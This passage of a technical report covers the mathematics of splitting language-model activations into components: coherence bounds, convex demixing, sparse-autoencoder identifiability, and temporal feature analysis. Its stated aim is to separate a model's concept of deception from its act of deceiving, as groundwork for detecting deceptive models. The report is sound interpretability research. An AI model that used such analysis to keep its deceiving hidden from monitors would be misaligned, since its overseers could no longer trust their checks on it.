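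Such exact ties are uncommon. Of the 1,820 ways to place four spikes in 16 positions, only 140 allow one, and the weights must be equal in size. Ties in the $\ell_1$ norm are more common than ties in the count. If four spikes in one of these placements have weights 1, 1, 1 and 2, the spike code uses four atoms. Replacing one unit of each spike with the four Walsh atoms leaves one spike, so the new code uses five atoms. Both codes have an $\ell_1$ norm of 5, so minimising the norm can't distinguish them, even though the spike code uses fewer atoms.

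The tie is an extreme case of an uncertainty principle. In signal processing, the principle is that a signal can't be confined to a few moments and also to a few frequencies. Kutyniok gives a version for any two orthonormal bases. Take a vector of length one with $m_1$ nonzero weights in one basis and $m_2$ in the other. Each weight in the second basis is a sum of $m_1$ terms, each of them a weight in the first basis times an overlap of at most $\mu$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a sum is at most $\mu\sqrt{m_1}$. The squares of the $m_2$ weights add up to one, so

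$$m_1 m_2 \geq \frac{1}{\mu^2} \quad \text{and therefore} \quad m_1 + m_2 \geq \frac{2}{\mu}$$

In the example, the number of nonzero coefficients in one basis times the number in the other must be at least 16. A single spike has 1 in one basis and 16 in the other, which gives $1 \times 16$. The tied vector has 4 in each, which gives $4 \times 4$, and its total of 8 is the smallest possible for any nonzero vector.

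If two different codes produce the same vector, subtracting one from the other gives coefficients whose atoms sum to zero, so the spike part and the Walsh part of the difference are the same vector up to sign. By the uncertainty principle, the two codes must then have at least $2/\mu$ atoms between them. A code with fewer than $1/\mu$ atoms is therefore the sparsest, but minimizing the $\ell_1$ norm is only guaranteed to find it if it has fewer than $0.914/\mu$ atoms.

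### Unique codes and unique components

The theorems so far are about codes, but we only want the components.

Suppose an activation has two splits, $x = x_1 + x_2 = x_1' + x_2'$, where $x_1$ and $x_1'$ each use at most $k_1$ atoms of the first dictionary, and $x_2$ and $x_2'$ each use at most $k_2$ atoms of the second. The difference $v = x_1' - x_1 = x_2 - x_2'$ can then be written with at most $2k_1$ atoms of the first dictionary, and also with at most $2k_2$ atoms of the second. So the split is unique if no nonzero vector can be written both ways.

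The condition is also necessary. Given such a vector $v$, we can divide each of its codes in half and use the halves to construct an activation with two splits. For the tied vector this gives

$$(e_1 + e_2) - (w_1 + w_2) = -(e_3 + e_4) + (w_3 + w_4)$$

Both sides are the same activation, and each uses two spikes and two Walsh atoms. The spike component is $e_1 + e_2$ on the left and $-(e_3 + e_4)$ on the right, so the two splits share no active atoms.

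Ambiguity within one dictionary is harmless by comparison, because it leaves the split unchanged. If we add the atom $e' = (e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ to the spike dictionary, the vector $2e_1 + e_2$ has two more two-atom codes, $e_1 + \sqrt{2}\,e'$ and $2\sqrt{2}\,e' - e_2$, but both use only spike atoms. The coherence rises to 0.71 because $e'$ overlaps strongly with $e_1$ and $e_2$, so the general bound now covers only codes with one atom.

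The split of $2e_1 + e_2 + 5w_1$ is still unique among splits with at most two atoms from the enlarged spike dictionary and one Walsh atom. A second such split would move a nonzero vector from one component to the other. That vector would combine at most four atoms from the enlarged spike dictionary, so it would be nonzero at no more than five positions, since only $e'$ covers two. It would also combine at most two Walsh atoms. The number of positions times the number of Walsh atoms would then be at most 10, but the uncertainty principle requires at least 16.

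*Convexity in source separation* (McCoy, Cevher and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that depends only on the smallest $\ell_1$ norm with which a dictionary can represent a component, not on the particular code that achieves it. This matters for dictionaries like those of SAEs, where many atoms may be near-duplicates. A guarantee based on the coherence of the combined dictionary is weakened by two similar atoms for deception, even if both belong to the shared component.

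Aubel and colleagues measure the overlaps within each dictionary separately from those between the dictionaries. Their guarantee allows for noise and for codes that are only approximately sparse. The error is at most a constant times the noise level plus a constant times the total weight outside the largest $k_1$ and $k_2$ entries. Overlaps within a dictionary still limit the number of atoms the guarantee covers. With a coherence of 0.5 inside one dictionary and 0.01 between the two, it covers one atom, as does the simpler bound.

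### The bounds at the size of a language model

Suppose the two dictionaries have 65,536 atoms between them and the activations have 4,096 entries. With so many atoms, some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound gives the minimum. For $F$ atoms of length one in $D$ dimensions, the $F \times F$ matrix of all their inner products has rank at most $D$, and its diagonal entries add up to $F$. It follows that its squared entries add up to at least $F^2/D$. Removing the $F$ ones on the diagonal and averaging over the remaining $F(F-1)$ entries gives

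$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{F - D}{D\,(F - 1)}}$$

since the largest overlap can't be smaller than the root of the average squared one. For the sizes above this is about 0.015, and the general bound is then about 33.5. Even a perfectly arranged dictionary would be guaranteed a unique code only for 33 active atoms or fewer.

The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained used up to about 300 atoms per token on average. For the coherence condition to guarantee a unique split with 300 atoms, the coherence would have to be below 1/599. By the Welch bound, a dictionary with many more atoms than dimensions can have a coherence that low only if the activations have at least about 360,000 dimensions.

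A real dictionary can have much higher coherence than the minimum. If even one pair of atoms has an inner product of 0.5, the guarantee covers only one active atom. The three atoms in the plane from the start of the report have this coherence, and two active atoms are too many for them. Since $a_1 + a_2 = -a_3$, the sum of the first two atoms has a shorter code that uses only the third.

The bound depends only on the pair of atoms that overlaps most, but in thousands of dimensions one overlapping pair would not ordinarily prevent the separation of activations in which neither atom is active. An activation that violates the bound may therefore still have a unique split. The two main ways to get a less pessimistic answer are to use knowledge of which atoms are active and to consider typical orientations of the dictionaries instead of the worst one.

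### Using knowledge of which atoms are active

Clustered sparsity takes the first approach. Choose a set of important atoms in each dictionary, such as those active in the true components. For every atom in one dictionary, add up its absolute inner products with the important atoms of the other. The largest of these sums, in either direction, is the cluster coherence $\mu_c$. Kutyniok gives a guarantee for the analysis form of MCA when both dictionaries are Parseval frames:

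$$\lVert x_1^* - x_1 \rVert_2 + \lVert x_2^* - x_2 \rVert_2 \leq \frac{2\delta}{1 - 2\mu_c}, \quad \text{provided } \mu_c < \tfrac12$$

Here $x_1^*$ and $x_2^*$ are the computed components. The number $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute inner products between each true component and the atoms of its own dictionary that lie outside its important set.

This bounds the error in the components rather than in their codes. Overlaps within a dictionary don't affect $\mu_c$, but they can affect $\delta$, because a component made of one atom in a redundant dictionary also has nonzero inner products with neighbouring atoms, as in the scaled plane example.

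Suppose two orthonormal bases in 4,096 dimensions have one pair of atoms that overlap by 0.3, and no other overlap exceeds 0.02. The bound for two orthonormal bases allows three active atoms in total. If ten atoms are active in each component, possibly including the overlapping pair, then $\mu_c$ is at most $0.3 + 9 \times 0.02 = 0.48$, and the separation is perfect if the components are exactly sparse. But with $\mu_c = 0.48$ the error bound is $50\delta$, so a small amount of weight on other atoms makes the guarantee nearly worthless.

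The algorithm doesn't use the important sets, so one can choose them to get the best bound. Larger sets reduce $\delta$ but increase $\mu_c$. Knowing the sets doesn't always help. For example, every spike overlaps equally with every Walsh atom, so in 16 dimensions the cluster bound allows just one atom from each dictionary.

### Randomly rotated dictionaries

The other approach gives up guarantees that hold for every pair of dictionaries. In *Sharp recovery bounds for convex demixing, with applications*, McCoy and Tropp (2014) fix one orthonormal basis and rotate the other randomly. To demix, or separate a sum into its parts, they minimise the $\ell_1$ norm of one code while keeping the norm of the other no larger than its true value, which the analyst has to know.

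A component's descent cone is the set of directions in which it can change, at least slightly, without raising its $\ell_1$ norm. The method finds the right components exactly when no nonzero vector $v$ is in the descent cone of $x_1$ while $-v$ is in the descent cone of $x_2$. If such a $v$ existed, adding a little of it to $x_1$ and subtracting the same amount from $x_2$ would produce another split without raising either $\ell_1$ norm.

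Sparse components have narrow descent cones, and two narrow cones in random positions are unlikely to meet. To measure the size of a cone $C$, Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, use its statistical dimension:

$$\delta(C) = \mathbb{E}\, \lVert \Pi_C(g) \rVert_2^2$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and $\Pi_C(g)$ is the point of the cone closest to it. For a flat subspace this equals the ordinary dimension. They proved that if $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two descent cones, one of them randomly rotated, then separation

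- succeeds with probability at least $1 - \eta$ if $\delta(C_1) + \delta(C_2) \leq D - a_\eta \sqrt{D}$,
- succeeds with probability at most $\eta$ if $\delta(C_1) + \delta(C_2) \geq D + a_\eta \sqrt{D}$,

where $a_\eta = \sqrt{8 \log(4/\eta)}$. There is thus a sharp transition at the point where the two statistical dimensions add up to the dimension of the space. For $D = 4096$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the uncertain region extends about 443 on either side of it. McCoy, Cevher and colleagues interpret the statistical dimension as a component's degrees of freedom, so separation works when the two components together have fewer degrees of freedom than the signal has entries.

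This allows far more active atoms than the worst-case bounds do. One of McCoy and Tropp's applications separates a vector with entries $\pm 1$ from a sparse one. The cone for the $\pm 1$ vector has a statistical dimension of $D/2$, and they calculate that the transition occurs when about 19 per cent of the sparse vector's entries are nonzero. A vector that sparse must therefore also have a statistical dimension of about $D/2$, so two sparse components can each have just under 19 per cent of their atoms active. In 4,096 dimensions that is around 780 atoms each, compared with 58 in total under the best worst-case bound for two bases.

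McCoy and Tropp tested the theory by drawing random rotations in 100 dimensions, varying the sparsity of both components and recording how often the method recovered them. The line where recovery succeeded 50 per cent of the time almost coincided with the predicted transition. In a limited number of simulations, the Walsh basis and the discrete cosine transform behaved much like random rotations, even though they have exceptional signals such as our four tied spikes.

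Even when the rotation is random, the result describes the best the method can do, because it assumes the true norm of a component is known, and in practice it isn't. The usual alternative is to penalize both norms, but McCoy and Tropp note that there is no comprehensive theory of how to choose the penalty's strength. The theorem also assumes that the components are chosen independently of the rotation. When McCoy and Tropp let the sparse vector depend on the rotation and the $\pm 1$ vector, as an adversary might, the proportion of nonzero entries they could guarantee the method would tolerate fell from 19 per cent to 1.8 per cent.

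Activations also have a residual and may well be sums of more than two parts. *Polar Deconvolution of Mixed Signals* (Fan, Jeong and colleagues, 2020) gives error bounds for any number of randomly rotated components in the presence of noise. These bounds require an upper limit on the size of the noise. If the analyst sets this limit too low, even the true components may fail to satisfy the constraints. For an activation, the limit would have to cover everything the dictionaries can't represent.

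### Are related concepts randomly rotated?

Random rotation may be a reasonable approximation for unrelated concepts, because nothing obvious would make a network align its directions for deception with its directions for French. But we want to separate the concept of deception from the act of deceiving, and these are related.

In 4,096 dimensions, the inner product of two random unit vectors has a standard deviation of $1/64$, or about 0.016. An overlap of 0.3 would be about 19 standard deviations from zero, so it would practically never happen under the random model. An overlap that large would not be surprising between a concept and a behaviour that involves it, because a network that responds to both in similar ways could use the same later-layer weights for both if their directions were similar. Amelunxen and colleagues describe random rotation as the favourable case, in which the two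 structures don't interact, and McCoy and Tropp don't cover more coherent cases.

The assumption of independence is doubtful for the same reason. In the random model, the atoms active in one component have no systematic relation to those active in the other. But a model that is deceiving someone probably also represents deception, so the atoms active together would tend to be the ones that overlap. This is closer to the malicious case than to the typical one, so I would not apply the 19 per cent figure to this split, though the worst-case bounds are probably too strict for it.

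Overlap also makes a unique split less accurate. Suppose we know that only the shared atom $a$ and the specific atom $b$ are active, and the activation contains noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. If $a \cdot b = c$, the least-squares estimate of each weight has a standard deviation of $\sigma / \sqrt{1 - c^2}$. For $c = 0.9$ that is $2.3\sigma$, and for $c = 0.99$ it is $7.1\sigma$. When $c$ is positive, the two errors tend to have opposite signs, so part of one component tends to be wrongly assigned to the other.

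If we know both dictionaries, we can compute the overlaps and the cluster coherence for the active atoms instead of assuming random rotation. But all these results also assume that the dictionaries are correct. As with the activation $(3,1)$ at the start of the report, a different pair of dictionaries can give a different split that is just as exact and unique.

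## Why learning the dictionaries leaves the split undetermined

The uniqueness results so far assume that both dictionaries are known. For activations they are not, so researchers have to learn them, which adds two problems. First, two training runs may produce different atoms or different codes. Second, even if every run found the same atoms, nothing about an atom would show whether it belongs to the shared component or the specific one.

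### One dictionary, learned twice

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if any two independent training runs on unlimited data end with almost the same dictionary and almost the same codes, apart from the order and sign of the atoms. If $A$ and $A'$ are the two dictionary matrices and $z(x)$ and $z'(x)$ the two codes of an activation, this means that

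$$A \approx A' \Pi^T \quad \text{and} \quad z(x) \approx \Pi\, z'(x)$$

for some matrix $\Pi$ that has a single entry of $1$ or $-1$ in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Agreement between runs doesn't make the atoms correct, since both runs could find the same wrong ones. But if the runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

In practice, dictionaries from different training runs differ a good deal. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 atoms on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the runs shared just 30 per cent of their atoms. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), who argue that researchers should prioritise consistency, report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched atoms from different runs. These figures measure different things,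 so both can be true. If 30 per cent of the atoms had a perfect counterpart and the rest had one with a similarity of 0.71, the average would also be about 0.80.

Even identical dictionaries can give different codes. Suppose two runs both find these four atoms in a plane:

$$a_1 = (1,0), \quad a_2 = (0,1), \quad a_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2,1), \quad a_4 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1,2)$$

The activation $(3,3)$ equals both $3a_1 + 3a_2$ and $\sqrt5\,a_3 + \sqrt5\,a_4$. Many current SAEs are TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest weights and set the others to zero instead of using an $\ell_1$ penalty. For $k = 2$, both codes are allowed and exact, so they have the same loss. Suppose we have already decided that $a_1$ and $a_3$ are shared and $a_2$ and $a_4$ are specific. The first code splits the activation into $(3,0) + (0,3)$ and the second into $(2,1) + (1,2)$.

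Nelson and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any $k \ge 2$, they construct a dictionary for which, given any continuous encoder, another encoder is just as accurate and just as sparse but activates different atoms on some inputs. So a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. They don't show how often this happens, and their dictionary is extreme because all its atoms lie in a space of only $k$ dimensions.

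A dictionary's spark is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that a code with at most $k$ atoms is unique if the spark exceeds $2k$. Any three atoms in a plane are dependent, so the spark there is 3 and only codes with one atom are guaranteed to be unique. The smallest dependent set among the spikes and Walsh atoms in 16 dimensions consists of the four spikes and four Walsh atoms that tie, so the spark is 8 and codes with up to three atoms are unique, as before. According to Wang and colleagues, Song and co-authors showed that a TopK SAE with perfect reconstruction must have a spark above $2k$, which makes its atoms unique up to order and scale. SAEs trained on language models leave a residual, so they don't meet the condition of perfect reconstruction.

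### Atoms that occur together

Nelson and colleagues look for a condition that one can check on a trained SAE. They start from the restricted isometry property, which requires that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert_2^2 \leq \lVert A z \rVert_2^2 \leq (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert_2^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse code $z$. Any small group of atoms must therefore be close to perpendicular. For two atoms with inner product $c$, the smallest possible $\delta$ is $|c|$. Checking every group is out of the question, since there are more than $10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 atoms from 4,096. The approximate restricted isometry property only requires the inequality for groups that actually occur, namely the atoms active on one input together with those active on another. A pair of nearly parallel atoms then does no harm if no two inputs ever bring them together, although with independently drawn inputs that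 can only happen if one of them is never active.

They prove that two SAEs with this property have nearly the same dictionary and codes if their reconstruction errors are small, the weights vary enough and the combinations of active atoms are rich enough. They strengthened the assumption about the weights after the paper was accepted, when a computer-checked version of the proof exposed a gap. How small the errors must be depends on the data, but their formula gives a rough ceiling of about 0.013 on any input for activations of length one and 40 active atoms. The most accurate SAE they trained on a language model has a typical error of 0.38. The theorem therefore gives conditions that would make SAEs identifiable, but it doesn't apply to current ones.

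The richness assumption is more troublesome for our purpose. It requires every atom to have two inputs whose active sets share that atom and no other. Let $a$ be an atom for the concept of deception and $b$ an atom for the act of deceiving, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors. When the model reads about deception, the activation is $a$, and when it deceives, the activation is $a + b$. If the model never deceives without also representing deception, then any two inputs that activate $b$ both activate $a$, so the assumption fails for $b$.

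If we replace the atom $b$ with $b' = (a+b)/\sqrt2$, the reading activation is still $a$, but the deceiving activation becomes $\sqrt2\,b'$, which takes one atom instead of two and has an $\ell_1$ norm of 1.41 instead of 2. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the dictionary that mixes the concept into the behaviour's atom. The atom $a$ is then active when the model reads about deception and inactive when it deceives, so it looks specific to reading. Interpretability researchers call this problem absorption, and *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the common defects of SAEs. More consistent training wouldn't help, since every run might find $b'$.

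### How stable the improved versions are

Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active at a time, on artificial data with a known dictionary and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. They compared four versions. TopK is the standard one. AbsTopK keeps the weights that are largest in absolute value, so one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. iSAE adds a penalty on overlaps between atoms likely to be active together, and iSAE-ME also computes the code in five refinement steps instead of one.

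| Version | Atom similarity, artificial data | Code overlap, artificial data | Atom similarity, Pythia | Code overlap, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Atom similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms from two runs. Code overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either. With 40 active atoms in each run, an overlap of 0.398 means about 23 of them are the same in both runs, and 0.631 means about 31.

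On artificial data, the full set of changes makes the SAE almost perfectly reproducible. On Pythia, allowing negative weights makes the codes more stable, but the other two changes make them less stable again. The most refined version reconstructs the activations best, with a squared error of 0.148 against 0.166 for TopK, but is the least stable. The overlap penalty worked better on a vision model, where it raised the code overlap from 0.524 to 0.585.

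The penalty did reduce the overlaps between atoms. For an average atom in a group of 80 likely to be active together, the squared inner products with the other 79 added up to 0.183 in AbsTopK and 0.114 in iSAE. Random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.103, so little overlap was left to remove. Nelson and colleagues also computed codes from the finished dictionaries with a separate search algorithm, and there the penalty raised the overlap between runs from 0.398 to 0.472. So the dictionary had improved, but the SAE's own encoder didn't benefit. They suspect the main remaining obstacle is the training process.

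An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this suspicion. They generated data from 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. The true dictionary is almost certainly the only exact solution in this case, but ordinary SAEs trained on the data didn't find it. The SAEs had an average similarity of just 0.479 to the true atoms and 0.572 to each other.

Their remedy is an ordered SAE, trained so that the first atom alone, the first two, the first three and so on each reconstruct the data as well as possible. It reached a similarity of 0.814 to the true atoms. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, it was less consistent on average than the comparison SAEs, but more consistent for the atoms early in the order. In theory the order follows how often the atoms occur. Treating the early atoms as shared would still require choosing a cutoff, and a frequently used atom may represent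 punctuation.

As with the enlarged spike dictionary, instability among the atoms of one component would not harm a split, but this helps only once we know which atoms are shared.

### Two dictionaries learned from the same data

Suppose training is perfectly reliable and we use it to learn both dictionaries of MCA at once. For activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the obvious loss is

$$L(A_1, A_2) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{z^{(1)},\, z^{(2)}} \lVert x_i - A_1 z^{(1)} - A_2 z^{(2)} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \left( \lVert z^{(1)} \rVert_1 + \lVert z^{(2)} \rVert_1 \right)$$

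Place the dictionaries side by side as $A = [A_1\ A_2]$ and stack the two codes into one list $z$. Then $A_1 z^{(1)} + A_2 z^{(2)}$ is $Az$, and the two norms add up to $\lVert z \rVert_1$, so

$$L(A_1, A_2) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{z} \lVert x_i - A z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

This is the loss for a single pooled dictionary, so, as with an SAE, it doesn't depend on how the atoms are grouped. This is also true if we limit the number of active atoms instead of penalising the $\ell_1$ norm, as long as the limit applies to the two codes together.

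With six atoms divided three and three, there are $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ equally good assignments, or ten if it doesn't matter which component is called the first. For the activation $x = 2a_1 + a_2 + 3a_5$, the first component is $2a_1 + a_2$ if the first dictionary is $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$, but $2a_1 + 3a_5$ if it is $\{a_1, a_4, a_5\}$. Each of the three active atoms can be in either dictionary, so the 20 assignments give eight different splits of this activation, including two in which one component is the whole activation and the other is zero. If the dictionary sizes can also vary, there are $2^6 = 64$ assignments, and each additional atom doubles the number.

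More data doesn't help, because the equality holds for every dataset. Lower coherence doesn't help either. MCA's second requirement, that a component must not be sparse in the other dictionary, doesn't settle the assignment, because a good pool of atoms satisfies it however we divide them. Suppose the pool has spark $\sigma$ and a component uses $k_1$ atoms from the first dictionary. If $m$ atoms from the second could also build it, these $k_1 + m$ atoms would be linearly dependent, so $m$ is at least $\sigma - k_1$. In the pool of 16 spikes and 16 Walsh atoms, the spark is 8, so a component made of one atom needs at least seven from the other dictionary under every assignment. We could put half the spikes and half the Walsh atoms into each dictionary, and the two components would still count as morphologically different.

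Dividing signals into spikes and Walsh atoms made sense because of what we knew about signals before looking at the data. To learn the division, we must treat the two dictionaries differently in some way.

The simplest way to distinguish the two dictionaries is to set different penalties for using their atoms, $\lambda_1$ for the first and a larger $\lambda_2$ for the second. If the first dictionary has no size limit, every atom will end up in it. If it has a limit, it will contain the atoms with the largest total weight over the dataset, because swapping a heavily used atom in the second dictionary for a lightly used one in the first always lowers the loss. This determines the assignment (barring ties), but "shared" now means "heavily used".

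Researchers in signal processing make the dictionaries differ in more informative ways. Peyré, Fadili and Starck (2010), in *Learning the Morphological Diversity*, keep fixed dictionaries for the cartoon and for simple oscillating patterns, and learn a dictionary of small patches only for complicated textures. The fixed dictionaries represent edges and regular waves, so training pushes the learned one to specialise in the rest. Kutyniok recommends separate training data for each component, which also works because each dictionary then has its own loss.

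The work on dynamic mode decomposition mentioned earlier uses how a video changes over time. It fits a linear map that takes each frame to the next. The map's eigenvectors are patterns in the image, and each pattern's eigenvalue describes whether it stays, fades or oscillates. A pattern with eigenvalue 1 stays the same from frame to frame, while one with eigenvalue $-1$ flips sign at each frame. Clustering the eigenvalues sorts the patterns into dictionaries, one for each kind of motion.

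For activations, one could use labelled conditions or compare two models, as partitioned crosscoders do. A single model's activations also have some structure without any labels, most obviously the order of the tokens.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, observe that the loss of an ordinary SAE is a sum over tokens, so shuffling the tokens doesn't change it. In Bayesian terms, minimising this loss means estimating the most probable codes under the assumption that each token's code is drawn independently of the others. Activations don't fit this assumption. The space spanned by the activations of the 500 preceding tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of an activation's variance, whereas a random 500-dimensional subspace of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would account for about 22 per cent. Lubana and colleagues also found that activations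 use more dimensions later in a text, whereas a TopK SAE allows every token the same number of atoms.

An independence assumption in the loss doesn't force the codes to be independent, since an SAE will reproduce whatever correlations it needs to reconstruct the data. But it gives training no reason to keep what persists apart from what changes. Temporal Feature Analysis provides one by writing the activation at token $t$ as

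$$x_t \approx A z_{p,t} + A z_{n,t}$$

where $A z_{p,t}$ is the predictable component and $A z_{n,t}$ the novel one. Both use the same dictionary, and the difference is in how the codes arise.

1. A ReLU encoder turns the activation of every token into a list of nonnegative numbers.
2. An attention module compares the list for the current token with those for all earlier tokens and gives each earlier token a weight. The weights are nonnegative and add up to one.
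3. The predictable code is the weighted average over the earlier tokens, $z_{p,t} = \sum_{i<t} \alpha_{t,i} v_i$, where $v_i$ is computed from $x_i$ and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight. It can have any number of nonzero entries.
4. An ordinary TopK encoder receives what is left, $x_t - A z_{p,t}$, and turns it into the sparse novel code.

Training minimises the reconstruction error of the sum. Only the novel code has to be sparse, while the predictable code may be dense but has to come from the past. Exchanging the two codes would break both restrictions, so the previous symmetry argument no longer applies. The name "predictable" is slightly misleading because the current activation helps choose the weights. The predictable component is the part of $x_t$ that one can assemble from earlier tokens when $x_t$ is already known.

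Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. It reconstructed them about as well as ordinary SAEs, with a normalised squared error of 0.139 on web text, the same as the best SAE. The predictable component made up 74 to 81 per cent of the reconstruction's length but alone explained only 11 to 17 per cent of the variance, compared with about 65 per cent for the novel component. A component can be long without explaining much variance if it changes little. Some of the predictable component's length may be the average activation, which any earlier token would supply.

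The predictable and novel codes separate by speed. The researchers divided a text's activations into slow and fast frequencies with about equal energy, then scored each half's similarity to each code from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so their codes mix the two halves but are more similar to the fast one.

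Several experiments looked at what the predictable code contains:

- In 50 stories generated by GPT-5 with sudden changes of event, predictable codes were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Novel codes and SAE codes showed little such difference.
- In sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be the verb, the similarities between the predictable codes of subject, verb and object were about the same as in unambiguous versions of the sentences. Lubana and colleagues conclude that the code reflects the correct reading. An average over earlier tokens would tend to make neighbouring phrases similar in any sentence, however, so this is weaker evidence than the stories.
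- They also gave the model a random walk on a grid of nine words. A two-dimensional projection of the predictable codes reproduced the grid. Replacing the code of the last word with that of another word changed the model's next-word predictions as the grid implies for four of the nine words, and for two of those four the novel code worked as well.
- In a thousand chat conversations, only the predictable code cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's.

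Although both codes could use every atom, they came to use largely different ones. About 2,000 atoms mainly served the predictable code and about 8,000 the novel code, with around 10 per cent of the activity on atoms that mainly served the other code. A version with two separate dictionaries from the start performed similarly. So a difference in how the codes arise can lead training to divide the atoms between them, even though the loss for a pooled dictionary doesn't determine the division.

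The assignment isn't always reliable, because the components compete to explain the activation. In some runs the novel code suddenly took over, leaving nothing for the predictable code to explain. This was rare for Gemma but frequent for Llama-3.1-8B until the researchers changed the novel code's sparsity rule. The total loss curve looks smooth even while the two codes trade places, so it can't be used to detect the problem. At a deeper layer of Llama, the predictable component never became the larger one. The researchers think this is a property of the network, which may discard context it no longer needs just before it predicts the next token. It could also be another case of unsuccessful training.

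### Slow and fast, concept and behaviour

Even if the split works as intended, it can't reliably separate the concept of deception from the act of deceiving, because each can be slow or fast.

| | Lasts for many tokens | Lasts for a few tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of deception | A novel about a swindler | One mention of a forged cheque in a long history book |
| Act of deceiving | A cover story kept up through a whole reply | One false figure in an otherwise accurate report |

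If a model starts to deceive at the tenth token of its reply and continues, whatever accompanies deceiving in its activations is new only at that token. From the eleventh token on, the context contains it, and the attention module can copy it into the predictable component. The concept of deception is likewise new when a text first mentions it, and can be copied from the context afterwards. At each token, deceiving and the concept of deception are likely to be on the same side of the split.

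The results on real text suggest a similar mismatch. The predictable component contained the information about whether the user or the assistant is speaking, which the model would need to represent who is deceiving whom. One of the atoms that Lubana and colleagues examined in the novel code responds to words and phrases about manipulation. It is closer to a concept than to a behaviour, and it was in the fast-changing component because the phrases come and go.

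### Temporal SAEs and partitions fixed in advance

Bhalla and colleagues also use the order of tokens, but they divide the atoms before training. In their Temporal SAE, the first 20 per cent of the atoms are "high-level" and the other 80 per cent "low-level". The loss has three terms. The high-level atoms must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, all the atoms together must reconstruct it too, and a contrastive term makes the high-level codes of neighbouring tokens similar. For a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, with high-level codes $h_t^{(i)}$ and $h_{t-1}^{(i)}$, the contrastive term averages

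$$-\log \frac{\exp s\big(h_t^{(i)}, h_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(h_t^{(i)}, h_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

and a mirrored version of it, where $s$ is the cosine similarity. It is small if a token's high-level code is more similar to that of its own neighbour than to those of tokens from other texts. Without the comparison with other texts, a constant code would be a perfect solution.

The first two terms already distinguish the groups, because the first group must reconstruct the activation by itself. A Matryoshka SAE has only those terms, but its groups didn't specialise by subject, and probes could recover topic, context and grammar almost entirely from the first group. The groups did specialise with the contrastive term. When Bhalla and colleagues tested their SAEs on exam questions, high-level codes clustered by subject and by question, and low-level codes clustered by part of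 speech. On Gemma-2-2B, the high-level atoms also changed more smoothly from token to token than the first group of the Matryoshka SAE (0.10 against 0.15, where lower is smoother), and both SAEs explained 75 per cent of the variance.

The analyst still chooses the size of the groups, and that choice affects what they contain. On Pythia-160M, a half-and-half division raised the accuracy of probes for which question a token came from by 0.09 and lowered the accuracy for part of speech by 0.08. Pairing each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour had a similar effect, with changes of $+0.11$ and $-0.10$. The designers of persistent SAEs, another variant for sequences, object to fixing such a partition in advance. Their objection seems right to me, at least for a split into two, because words, sentences, topics and conversations all last for different lengths of time,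 and there is no obvious point where "low-level" should end.

This split is intended to separate meaning from grammar, so it would be surprising if it also separated concepts from behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues compared the codes of responses that human raters had chosen or rejected in a dataset about harmlessness. In many of these pairs, the rejected response complies with a harmful request and the chosen one is an unhelpful or irrelevant sentence. The atoms that were more active on rejected responses included one for crime and malicious activities, and others for formal language and quotations, which the researchers traced to the rejected responses being longer. The crime atom would presumably also be active when the model summarises a crime report. It represents the topic of the response, which in this dataset is correlated with what the model is doing.

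High-level atoms were also better for steering. Across 30 atoms, adding their directions to the activations changed the subject of the model's text with less damage to its coherence than adding the directions of atoms from other SAEs. So the high-level atoms influence the output as their descriptions suggest, but changing what a text is about is different from changing whether the model deceives.

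### A region's centre and the offset from it

Position in activation space can take the place of time. A mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model, divides the space into overlapping regions and describes an activation in region $r$ as

$$x = m_r + W_r u + \text{noise}$$

where $m_r$ is the centre of the region, the few columns of the matrix $W_r$ are the directions in which activations in that region mainly vary, and $u$ holds the activation's coordinates along them. The centre is then one component and the offset $W_r u$ the other. The two can't trade places, because every activation in a region has the same centre, while the offsets average to zero.

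In this model, "shared" means common to all activations in a region, so the split between shared and specific components depends on where the regions are. If there is only one region, its centre is the average of all activations, and if every activation has its own region, all offsets are zero. Between these extremes, the analyst chooses the number of regions and the fit determines their positions.

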